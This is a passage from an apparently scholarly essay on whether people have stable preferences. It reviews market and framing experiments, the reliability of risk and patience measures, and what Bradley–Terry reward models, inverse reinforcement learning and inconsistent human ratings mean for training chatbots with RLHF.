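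Kahneman objected to this division of labour in a comment on Plott's chapter. He compared it to a science of vision that took accurate sight for granted and explained only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. He argued that a theory of choice should likewise explain both how people manage to be consistent and why they sometimes fail.

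Plott's hypothesis predicts that, with experience, people's choices will become consistent with the prices they put on the options, and that people whose valuations initially differ for arbitrary reasons will converge. The hypothesis is hard to refute if its defenders can always ask for more practice, but it would count against it if either prediction kept failing after plenty of practice with real money.

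Some of the evidence that experience makes preferences more consistent is impressive. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used money pumps on people who had reversed their preferences between bets. The participants soon stopped contradicting themselves, and they avoided being money-pumped when offered new bets. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren later found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose any money. However, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that hardly anyone meets a money pump outside a confidence trick. Researchers therefore have to study ordinary markets to find out what people learn from everyday experience.

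The economist John List used sports card shows to study the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. In a classic 1989 experiment on the effect, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, however popular the mug was. For example, if 70% of people prefer the mug, then 30% of those given a mug would swap it, as would 70% of those given chocolate, for an average of 50%.

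List found that people who frequently traded cards showed no significant endowment effect. But people who are happy to part with their possessions may be more likely to become traders. To rule this out, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, randomly encouraged some people to trade. He recruited 60 visitors to a show near Chicago who made no trades in a typical month, gave each a piece of sports memorabilia and offered to swap it for another. He then gave a random half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to trade, along with a lottery ticket for every trade they made. He repeated the swap test, with different goods, after about three months and again at the end of the six-month study.

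At first, 10% of the group that later traded accepted the swap, as did 13% of the others. By the last test, those figures had risen to 55% and 21%. Since List assigned trading experience at random, this is much better evidence than a comparison of experienced traders with novices. He warns that the samples were small, and that people he had rewarded for trading may have thought he wanted them to trade.

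A swap rate alone also may not show whether people know what they want, because people who knew exactly which item they preferred would swap half the time, and so would people who tossed a coin. List's traders clearly became less attached to what they owned, but this does not show that they had learned how much one item was worth to them relative to the other. He had earlier found that experienced card traders also readily swapped mugs and chocolate bars, which suggests that they had learned to be comfortable with swapping in general. Experience did not remove every inconsistency either, since List found that even professional dealers would offer less for a set of cards when a few cards in poor condition were added to it.

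Prices give more information than swaps. In another of List's studies, experienced participants asked about $17 less than inexperienced ones when selling, but offered only $2 to $4 more when buying. He suggests that a novice's buying price is therefore closer to her true valuation, and that survey designers could combine the two prices accordingly:

true valuation = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20

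For someone who would pay $10 but would not sell for less than $30, the formula gives $13. It works only if experience brings people closer to their own true valuations. But experienced traders have also seen many prices, which could have changed their valuations.

### Learning or following the price

In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* that market prices might shape preferences. In this *shaping effect*, people move their valuations towards prices they have seen, even when those prices contain no information about what the good is worth to them.

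The gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask can shrink even when nobody learns anything about the good, and this is easily mistaken for learning. Suppose five buyers bid £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6 for a mug, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, £5. Five other people, who already own mugs, ask for £6, £7, £8, £9 and £10, and the one asking least sells at the second-lowest figure, £7. The middle buyer has offered £4 and the middle seller has asked for £8. If everyone then adopts the price they have just seen, buyers will offer £5 and sellers will ask for £7, which halves the gap from £4 to £2.

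Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler ran auctions of this kind with ten people and real mugs, and buyers' offers did rise while sellers' asking prices fell. They also ran auctions in which the ninth-ranked figure set the price, so the price was near the bottom of the buyers' offers and near the top of the sellers' asking prices. In those auctions, offers fell and asking prices rose. If people were discovering how much they liked mugs, it is hard to see why the pricing rule would change what they discovered.

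The same problem affects some of the evidence that markets eliminate preference reversals. In a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether, people reversed less often as they repeated an auction for bets, but their asking prices also followed earlier market prices. The market price was the second-lowest asking price, which is low by design. People are usually least sure what the riskier bet is worth to them, so a low market price will lower their valuation of that bet the most and make reversals rarer, even if nobody has discovered a preference.

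People move towards the market price both when it shapes their valuations and when they learn from costly mistakes, so the movement alone doesn't separate shaping from learning. Suppose a seller values a lottery ticket at £4 but asks for £6. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale she would have liked. She then lowers her asking price, which brings it closer to both her true valuation and the market price. If the market price is £3, she keeps the ticket, as she would have if she had asked for £4. Her mistake cost her nothing, so if she still lowers her asking price, she must be following the market.

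Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, designed an experiment around this difference. They put owners of a poor lottery, worth £3.40 on average, in the same market as owners of a much better one, worth £12.60. The rules kept the price between £7 and £9, so an owner of the poor lottery could ask for considerably more than it was worth to her and still sell at an excellent price. She had no costly mistakes to learn from, so if her asking price kept rising, the market price was shaping it. The researchers then regrouped the participants so that everyone in a market owned the same lottery, which made mistakes costly again. Prices shaped valuations extensively in the first stage, and the second stage sometimes weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

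They also tested whether trading makes people's valuations converge when they start out different. All 204 participants took part in markets for a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, worth £3.45 on average. Before trading, they guessed the price in another group by choosing from a list of ranges. One list began at "£20 or more" and the other at £1 to £2, and this difference shifted people's guesses and then their own valuations. In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 with the high list and £6.90 with the low one. After eight rounds, the prices were £6.33 and £4.38.

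Both prices moved towards the lottery's average payout, so people were evidently learning something. But after eight rounds, an irrelevant list still made a difference of nearly £2. Isoni and colleagues concluded that people probably have some kind of underlying preferences, and that irrelevant influences can have a lasting effect on them.

A simpler test requires only that people be assigned to markets at random. If people are discovering their own preferences, average valuations should be similar across markets at both the start and the end. If they are following the price, valuations will converge within each market while the averages of different markets move apart. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, ran this test by randomly assigning 200 students to 32 markets. The students tasted a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink, then said how much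 they would need to be paid to drink it. Because they had already tasted it, they didn't have to rely on market prices to judge how unpleasant it was.

In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in what people asked for, about what chance alone would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%, because the variation within markets had more than halved and the variation between them had tripled. People who agreed to the price drank the mixture immediately, so they were getting the kind of practice Plott had in mind. However, the experimenters wrote everyone's figures on a blackboard, so some participants may have followed the group rather than the price.

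In the 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues used a market in which the median valuation set the price. Shaping could move other traders' valuations towards that price, but not the median trader's, because hers already matches it. Any change in her valuation must have another cause. Over six rounds, 175 students bought and sold two bets, a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4. At first, the median trader's selling price for the riskier bet was on average £1.65 higher than the buying price. By the sixth round, the difference had fallen to 20p and was no longer statistically significant.

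That result supports Plott, but preference reversals did not go away. There were 59 reversals between the students' selling prices and their choices in the first round and 61 in the last. With their buying prices, the number went from 49 to 53. Loomes and colleagues suggest that repeated trading teaches people how an auction works, so they stop haggling and become less attached to what they own. They do not learn from it that they are giving the prize too much weight when they name a price.

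In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found little sign that people followed earlier prices, but people bid less after a bad result. A moderate amount of trading removed the usual preference reversals, and further trading produced the opposite kind. In *Much ado about extremes*, Beraldo found that the price influenced people, but less than half as much when they could also see the most extreme asking prices. People may follow the price partly because it is the only information they have.

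Most of these experiments have a limitation that favours Plott's view. In the lottery markets, participants didn't find out what a lottery had paid until the end, so they could learn about the auction and each other but not about how they liked the results. Someone who buys coffee every morning gets much better feedback. Tufano's students are the exception, since those who accepted the price tasted what they had agreed to, and their valuations still followed the price. But six drinks of vinegar provide much less experience than years of buying coffee.

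### Liking things one has never met

People need not depend on markets to discover their preferences. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that research on constructed preferences had neglected *inherent preferences*, which are dispositions to like or dislike things that a person may not have come across and that may not exist yet. Somebody could have been disposed to love touchscreens in 1990, but nobody could have found this out by asking her.

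Constructed preferences can differ from inherent ones, as in the choice of a pillow. A shopper who sees soft, medium and firm pillows may choose the medium one because it seems a safe compromise. If the shop replaced the soft pillow with an extra-firm one, the firm pillow would be in the middle and she might choose that instead. But how well she sleeps on each pillow depends on her neck, which the display does not affect.

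This also suggests that experiments may exaggerate how often people construct their preferences. To show that a display affects choices, an experimenter has to offer options that people find almost equally attractive, because a small influence will not make anyone choose something they hate. Such experiments can show that a display sometimes changes what people choose, but they don't reliably measure how often people's likes and dislikes are strong enough to resist it.

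Three replies appeared with Simonson's article. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who had done much to develop the constructive view, answered that it had always allowed for stable preferences. Ravi Dhar and Nathan Novemsky encouraged researchers to study what people prefer, not just whether their choices are rational. Ran Kivetz, Oded Netzer and Rom Schrift wanted to combine psychologists' experiments with the statistical models that marketers use to estimate tastes.

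The main difficulty with inherent preferences is finding evidence for them. If a woman loves her first touchscreen, she may have been disposed to love it, or she may have formed the preference while using it. Simonson and Aner Sela offered indirect evidence in 2011 by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, were more alike than fraternal twins in how much they liked several things, including jazz, mustard and hybrid cars. Any genetic influence on liking hybrid cars must work through broader dispositions, because people don't inherit opinions about specific products.

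Inherent preferences are the strongest reason to think there is something for a system to find before a person has faced the options. But a shopper who is disposed to like firm pillows may not have a tradeoff rate between firmness and money. She might be certain to enjoy a firm pillow and still have no idea whether it is worth £20 or £60 to her. So Premise 2 can be true of her tradeoff rates even if it is false of her likes.

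### When the wording is evidence

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) offer a different defence of people's rationality in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*. They accept that people construct preferences but deny that this makes them irrational, arguing that people often respond to a frame because it gives them information. In a well-known example, people rate a medical treatment more highly when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. The difference looks like a mistake because the two statements describe the same outcome.

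But a doctor has to choose one of them, and her choice can be informative. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors mention survival 80% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one, and 40% of the time when it is worse. A patient who initially thinks the two are equally likely hears that 90% survive. The probability that the treatment is better than usual is now

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3

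If he hears instead that 10% die, the probability is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4

He should be more enthusiastic in the first case because he has better evidence that the treatment beats the alternative. He may still trade off safety against other things at the same rate in both cases.

Experiments support each step of this argument. People are more likely to call a half-full container "half empty" if it used to be full, so speakers' choice of words does depend on what they are comparing things with. Listeners, in turn, infer that a treatment is relatively effective when they hear about survival. When experimenters blocked such inferences, the framing effect became weaker. A patient who already knows that 85% of people survive the standard treatment can learn little from the wording.

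The options on a menu can be informative in the same way. In one experiment, people proposed salaries for programmers. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in an invented language, and the other had lower grades and had written 70. People who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades, but people who saw both offered more to the one with more experience. People who saw only one candidate couldn't tell whether 10 programs was a lot, which could explain the apparent reversal. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie asked the participants how many programs they now thought a typical applicant had written, and gave those estimates to new participants who each saw one candidate. The new participants' salaries showed the same reversal, so beliefs about the applicants were enough to produce it.

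Similar reasoning explains much of the attraction effect. In 1997, Drazen Prelec and two colleagues asked people how their tastes compared with other consumers' and how good each product on a menu was compared with the rest of the market. Those answers alone predicted most of the effect that a third option had on people's choices a week later.

This explanation works best when people lack information, so it does not easily extend to preference reversals between fully described bets. It also depends on the frame being informative. A patient can reasonably learn something from a doctor's choice of words, but not from a website that picks its wording at random. If he interprets both wordings the same way, the website will still change his answer, and a system that learns from that answer will mistake his belief about the treatment for a fact about what he values.

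### Asking again months later

If people constructed their preferences from nothing each time, their answers to the same question a few months apart would be almost unrelated. Researchers have tested this extensively for risk, patience and generosity. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

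Patience is fairly stable over time. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A 2024 meta-analysis by Shawn Gelino and colleagues, covering 39 samples, found an average correlation of 0.67 between people's earlier and later answers, and it was higher when people answered again within a month. In a 2009 study by Kris Kirby, the correlation was 0.77 after five weeks and 0.63 after 57 weeks.

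Suppose we pick two people at random and note which is more patient. If the scores follow a bell curve, a figure of 0.67 means that the same person will come out as more patient the second time in about 73% of cases, compared with 50% if the first answers were useless. People who made up their answers on the spot would be far less consistent. But an allocator who relied on the first answers would still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

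How stable people's risk preferences appear depends largely on how researchers measure them. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in 2017 and retested 109 of the adults six months later. People's general willingness to take risks, estimated mainly from self-reports, was very stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two tests, but it had little to do with how they behaved in choice tasks with real money. A 2025 meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, covering 358 measures and more than half a million people, similarly found that questionnaires gave more stable results than choice tasks. The different measures agreed so poorly that they may not all capture the same thing.

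The evidence on social preferences, such as generosity and trust, is thinner. In 2011 Ryan Murphy and colleagues introduced a task in which people repeatedly divide money between themselves and a stranger, and found a correlation of about 0.9 between results a week apart. The results are weaker over longer periods. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed the evidence in 2015 and added data from villagers in Paraguay whom researchers had followed for several years. Survey answers about social preferences were fairly stable, but behaviour in games with real money was much less so.

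A study of self-control by Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues in 2019 shows how large the gap can be. They retested 150 people after several months on a large set of measures, some of them about risk and patience. The typical reliability was about 0.67 for questionnaires and 0.31 for tasks. That may make the people doing the tasks look more erratic than they were, because

reliability = variation between people / (variation between people + variation within each person)

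If the variation within each person is 4 and the variation between people is also 4, the reliability is 0.5. If the variation between people is only 1, reliability falls to 0.2, even though each person is as consistent as before. Enkavi and colleagues found that tasks had low reliability largely because people differed less on them.

High correlations can also mislead, because they do not show whether everyone has changed in the same direction. Loomes and colleagues cite several studies in which people became more cautious over a long series of choices between lotteries. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but every tradeoff rate would be wrong.

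People are most consistent when they describe themselves in general terms, for example by rating their willingness to take risks at seven out of ten. But that rating doesn't provide a tradeoff rate, such as how much money someone would give up to avoid a particular risk. A choice task can provide one, but for risk at least, its results are often less stable than self-ratings.

### Where preferences are firm

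According to Premise 2, people often lack tradeoff rates until they face the options. The evidence supports this much better for some choices than for others. The experiments with traders and frames suggest that familiarity and practice help people form stable preferences. Having little to weigh up also helps. In a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir about a one-day sale of CD players, people were most likely to put off choosing when each option had an important advantage over the other. When the shop offered only a cheap Sony player at a good price, 34% said they would wait and find out more. That rose to 46% when it also offered a better but more expensive player, although the Sony was as much of a bargain as before. When the second player was plainly worse than the Sony, only 24% said they would wait.

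The table shows when a person is likely to have a firm preference before a system asks, and when she is more likely to form one in response to the question.

| Condition | Firmer | Less settled | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | She knows the good and the usual alternatives. | The good is new to her, or she cannot tell what counts as a high score. | McKenzie and colleagues report that wording matters less to people who know how well the standard treatment works. Salaries for programmers reversed when people did not know what experience was normal. |
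| Repeated choice | She has made the same kind of choice many times. | She makes the choice once or very rarely. | List found that months of trading made people more willing to swap. Loomes and colleagues found that six rounds closed the gap between buying and selling prices but left preference reversals in place. |
| Quick feedback | She soon finds out that a choice was a mistake. | She sees other people's prices, or learns the result much later. | Chu and Chu's participants stopped reversing once it cost them money. Where mistakes cost nothing, Isoni and colleagues found that valuations drifted towards the price. Tasting the drink at once did not prevent this for Tufano's students. |
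| Few conflicting attributes | One option is better in nearly every way she cares about. | Each option is better in some important way. | Tversky and Shafir found that people put off buying more often when a cheap player competed with a better one. |
| General or specific question | She describes a broad tendency, such as caution. | She has to give an exact rate for one tradeoff. | Bagaïni and colleagues found that questionnaires about risk gave more stable results than choice tasks. Patience is a partial exception, since choices between sooner and later payments are fairly stable. |

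## What behaviour can and cannot show about preferences

A system that allocates for people has to infer what they want from their past choices, even when those choices contradict each other. To do this, it needs a theory of how preferences lead to choices. The most widely used theory allows for only one kind of inconsistency.

### Turning choices into numbers

Economists often start from a *random utility model*, in which a person's utility for an option on any occasion has a fixed part and a random part:

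*U*(A) = *V*(A) + random error

The error covers her mood, a lapse of attention and anything else an observer cannot see. She picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that she picks A over B is

P = exp(*V*(A)) / (exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B)))

This is the *Bradley–Terry formula*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The odds that she picks A are P/(1 − P), and their logarithm is simply the gap between the two scores:

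ln(P / (1 − P)) = *V*(A) − *V*(B)

With a gap of 0, she picks each option half the time. With a gap of 1, she picks A 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%.

Companies use the formula to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. People compare two answers, a "reward model" learns scores that fit their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a series of proofs that fitting the formula recovers the true scores if people choose the way the formula assumes.

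The formula measures how much someone prefers an option by how often she picks it, so it can confuse consistency with strength of preference. Someone who slightly prefers one brand of salt and never makes a mistake will pick it every time, so the formula will assign her an enormous preference. A careless person with a strong preference can look the same as a careful person with a weak one. Tradeoff rates avoid this problem because they are ratios. If a degree of warmth adds 0.6 to a careful person's score and a pound adds 0.3, she would pay £2 for a degree. A more careless person with the same tastes might have figures of 0.3 and 0.15, which give the same rate. But a system that compared their scores directly would infer that the careful person cared twice as much about warmth.

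The formula also gives each option a single score, whatever it is compared with. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the gaps in score add up to 2, so they should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists only if the gaps sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, and that people who attend more closely to some comparisons than others will generally break this condition. Choices that fit the formula can still be misleading. A habit of favouring concise answers fits exactly, because it adds the same amount to the score of every concise answer. The habit then becomes part of the reward model's estimate of what people want, and the model may rank a short, poor answer above a longer one that they would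 prefer if they read both carefully.

### One person, two displays

The formula also assumes that the scores stay the same in every setting. Suppose a woman picks headphones A over headphones B 90% of the time when she sees them side by side, but only 30% of the time when the shop also shows the prices. Her log-odds of picking A are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 without prices, a strong preference for A, and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 with prices, a moderate preference for B.

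A system that pools equal numbers of choices from the two settings will find that she picks A 60% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which indicates a mild preference for A that she has in neither setting. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the system more confident in this wrong estimate. The estimate also depends on the mix of settings. If fewer than a third of the recorded choices came from the display without prices, the system would infer that she prefers B.

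A better model might explain both sets of choices with a single preference. Suppose A costs £4 more than B and she ignored cost when she saw no prices. Each extra pound then lowers the gap by (2.20 + 0.85)/4 = 0.76, so A is worth about £2.89 more to her than B. This fits both percentages exactly, but any two percentages could be fitted exactly, so testing the model requires a different price. If A cost only £2 more, the model predicts that she would pick it 66% of the time. If she picked it 35% of the time, seeing prices would itself seem to be changing how she chooses. If she had known the prices all along, the two displays would have offered her the same options, and cost could not explain the difference.

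The same arithmetic applies if the 90% and the 30% come from two different people. Pooling their choices is then a kind of vote under a rule nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the formula as a hidden way of deciding whose preferences count. A researcher who has only comparisons between pairs may be unable to tell that different preferences have been pooled, since a 60% share for A could come from one group who all mildly prefer it or from two groups with strong and opposite views. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers can identify the groups only if people rank at least three options.

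### What someone wants and how they decide

We could find a single preference for headphones only by assuming something about what the woman was thinking when she saw no prices. It would be better to learn this from her behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

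They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function*, *R*, records how much she wants to take each action in each situation. A *planner*, *p*, is how she decides, including all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her *policy*, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer can see only a person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case, in which the observer knows all of π and can predict everything the person will do. Even then, the observer can't work out what the person wants, because for any reward function there is a planner that turns it into the same behaviour.

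Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a man who eats Doritos whenever his kitchen has them. He may love Doritos, or he may prefer healthier food and give in to habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof adds three stranger explanations:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner would produce this behaviour whatever he wanted.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and always takes the action he wants most. His reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other.
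- He wants to avoid everything he does, and always takes the action he wants least. His reward is −1 for that action and 0 for any other.

All three predict that he will eat Doritos tonight, along with everything else he will ever do. But a smart kitchen designed to help him should buy more Doritos if the second is true and throw them away if the third is.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits would not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, and the silly ones contain little else. The second, for example, needs only a program for his behaviour and a line stating that he wants to do whatever the program does. A realistic explanation must also specify how his behaviour departs from what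 he wants, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what he will pay, and why it affects him more for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we start with the most sensible explanation and reverse everything the person wants, we can also have the planner, the part of the model that turns wants into decisions, reverse it again before deciding. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program describing the person is only slightly longer.

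Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are always more complex than silly ones. They support this with informal arguments, including that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational. The reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that favouring simple explanations cannot identify what people want.

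*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, has an older and milder version of the problem. Even when people choose perfectly, several goals may fit what they do. Watching them in other circumstances can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments allows a system to apply what it has learned in a new one, even if it has not fully identified their goals. Observing more environments does not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every environment.

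The same problem arises in the dispute about constructed preferences. The woman choosing headphones might have a stable preference that price tags distort, or her preference might change when she sees them. Both explanations can predict exactly the same choices. Even checking whether her inconsistency disappears with practice would show which is right only if we assume that practice brings people closer to what they want.

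### Assumptions that help

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree, so the proof does not make inference hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot supply them. One example would be that people do not usually want the opposite of everything they do.

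Psychologists have studied what these shared assumptions look like. In the *inverse decision-making* model of Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, an observer assumes that others usually choose what they like most, with some random error, and then reasons backwards using Bayes's rule:

P(tastes given choice) = P(choice given tastes) × P(tastes) / P(choice)

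Suppose each of three sweets, X, A and B, is worth either 1 or 2 to a stranger, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. If she picks X, the probability that it is worth 2 to her rises from 40% to about 56%. If she instead chose between two bags that both contained X, the probability would stay at 40%, because she would get X either way.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, and students judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X, the correlation was 0.90. Jern and colleagues also tried a model based on ten features of the choices, such as how many options the chooser had passed up. On choices not used to fit it, its correlations averaged 0.77 for sweets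 and 0.69 for shocks. A version designed to avoid overfitting did better, with 0.85 and 0.88. *The Child as Econometrician* uses a model similar to the first, borrowed from economics, to explain how young children infer what other people like.

These experiments are good evidence that people share assumptions about how others choose, but they don't test whether those assumptions are correct, because the choosers were imaginary and had no real tastes. If the man with the Doritos eats them out of habit, he makes the same mistake every evening, so an observer who treats every departure from someone's tastes as random error would misunderstand him.

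Researchers can instead build particular mistakes into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed a method that allows for false beliefs and for giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A system using such a method could consider whether he prefers doughnuts, wrongly believed the café was closed, or gave in to temptation. If he took a longer route the next day to avoid the doughnut shop, temptation would become the most likely explanation.

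A model can sometimes explain behaviour that looks irrational while still assuming stable preferences. The tenant in the earlier example was more likely to choose the £60 heating plan after the landlord added a plainly worse one. If she is unsure what the £60 plan is worth to her, seeing that it beats another plan gives her some evidence that it is good, so she may reasonably lean towards it even though her tradeoff rate has not changed. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind, based on *computational rationality*, the theory that people choose as well as they can given their mental limits. In this model, those limits are a rough sense of what each option is worth and an imperfect comparison of the options' features.

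De Peuter and colleagues tested the model on people's choices of which of two voting districts looked more compact. They used those choices to infer how people would rank larger sets of districts, then compared the inferred rankings with rankings from a separate task. The agreement was 0.62 for the new model and 0.16 for the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, this means the new model put about 81% of pairs in the same order as people did, and Bradley–Terry about 58%.

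This result bears on premise 4, because the researchers inferred preferences under one procedure and tested them under another. It suggests that when the procedure changes, a good psychological model can keep information that a simple one loses. However, compactness is closer to a judgement about shapes than to a preference, and the study used only six sets of rankings. Doing the same for jobs or homes would be much harder, because people may not have a stable ranking to recover.

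The experiment also shows why predicting choices well isn't enough. A rival model, which learned from data how the options on offer change the weight people give to each feature, predicted new choices between districts better than De Peuter and colleagues' main model. But its agreement with the separate rankings was only 0.29. A developer who chose the model with the more accurate predictions would have got the one that was worse at recovering the rankings. The rival was also better at predicting choices between hypothetical cars, which De Peuter and colleagues put down to a lack of data for training their own model.

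Another approach is to study the mistakes people make in tasks where we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from behaviour in such tasks. For example, if a company paid people for every point they scored in a game, it could assume that they wanted points and study how their play fell short. It could then use what it learned to infer their goals in other tasks, as long as they made the same kinds of mistakes there. That assumption is reasonable for driving in two similar cities, but doubtful for a game and a choice between surgical treatments.

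Looking at how people reach a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the four tens. She calls in either case, but she reasons from the cards in the first and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

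We can measure how long someone takes to decide, even though we usually can't inspect their reasoning. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that a choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly, and that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. A system that records response times could therefore learn something about the strength of a preference from a single choice. It would still have to assume that a slow response reflects a difficult choice rather than, for example, an interruption.

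### Four reasons for an unstable answer

A person who rates the same chatbot answer at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another may have no opinion about it. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*, an idea that goes back to Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that many Americans' answers to political questions had little to do with their answers to the same questions two years earlier, and these people seemed to be answering mainly because an interviewer had asked.

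She may instead have constructed an opinion each time. In this real case, someone had asked the chatbot whether Kanye West was a good role model, and it had declined to take a side. She might have thought the reply was balanced the first time and evasive the second. Unlike someone with no opinion, she would then have had reasons for both of her answers, and those reasons may reveal something about what she values.

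Unstable ratings may also come from a faulty measure. A respondent may have misunderstood the scale, or not known whether to rate an answer's accuracy or its tone. In 1975 Christopher Achen reanalysed the surveys Philip Converse had used and argued that vague questions could explain much of the instability. A faulty measure can also produce stable ratings. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind, both may answer consistently while rating different qualities.

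Finally, she may have a settled opinion and report it with random error, as the random utility model assumes. Averaging many of her ratings gives the right answer only in this case. If she has no opinion, the average doesn't measure one. If she constructs a different opinion in each setting, the average is a mixture of them, like the 0.41 for the headphones. If the measure is faulty, the average will be faulty too.

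Having no opinion is easy to confuse with being indifferent, because both lead people to split their choices evenly between two options. Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish indifference from having no opinion. Someone who finds two jobs exactly equal should nearly always take the one that comes with an extra £100, whereas someone who has no idea how to compare them may remain just as undecided.

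### What removing inconsistent people proves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using two sets of human ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. They proposed four tests of whether someone has a stable preference: asking the same question later, asking it in different words, reversing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same underlying value.

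The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and four to faulty measurement. In the remaining case, they judged that the person had a real opinion that was not yet settled.

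These figures don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries in that category.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

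Two of the pairs show why the cause of the inconsistency matters. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Random error would produce this pattern, and averaging would cancel it out. For the reactor pair, 24% gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a gap that averaging more people's ratings would not remove. Unless people saw a real difference between the requests, the wording shifted their ratings in one direction.

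Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent people changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by about 13 points. But their more detailed results show that the 13 points are the difference in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

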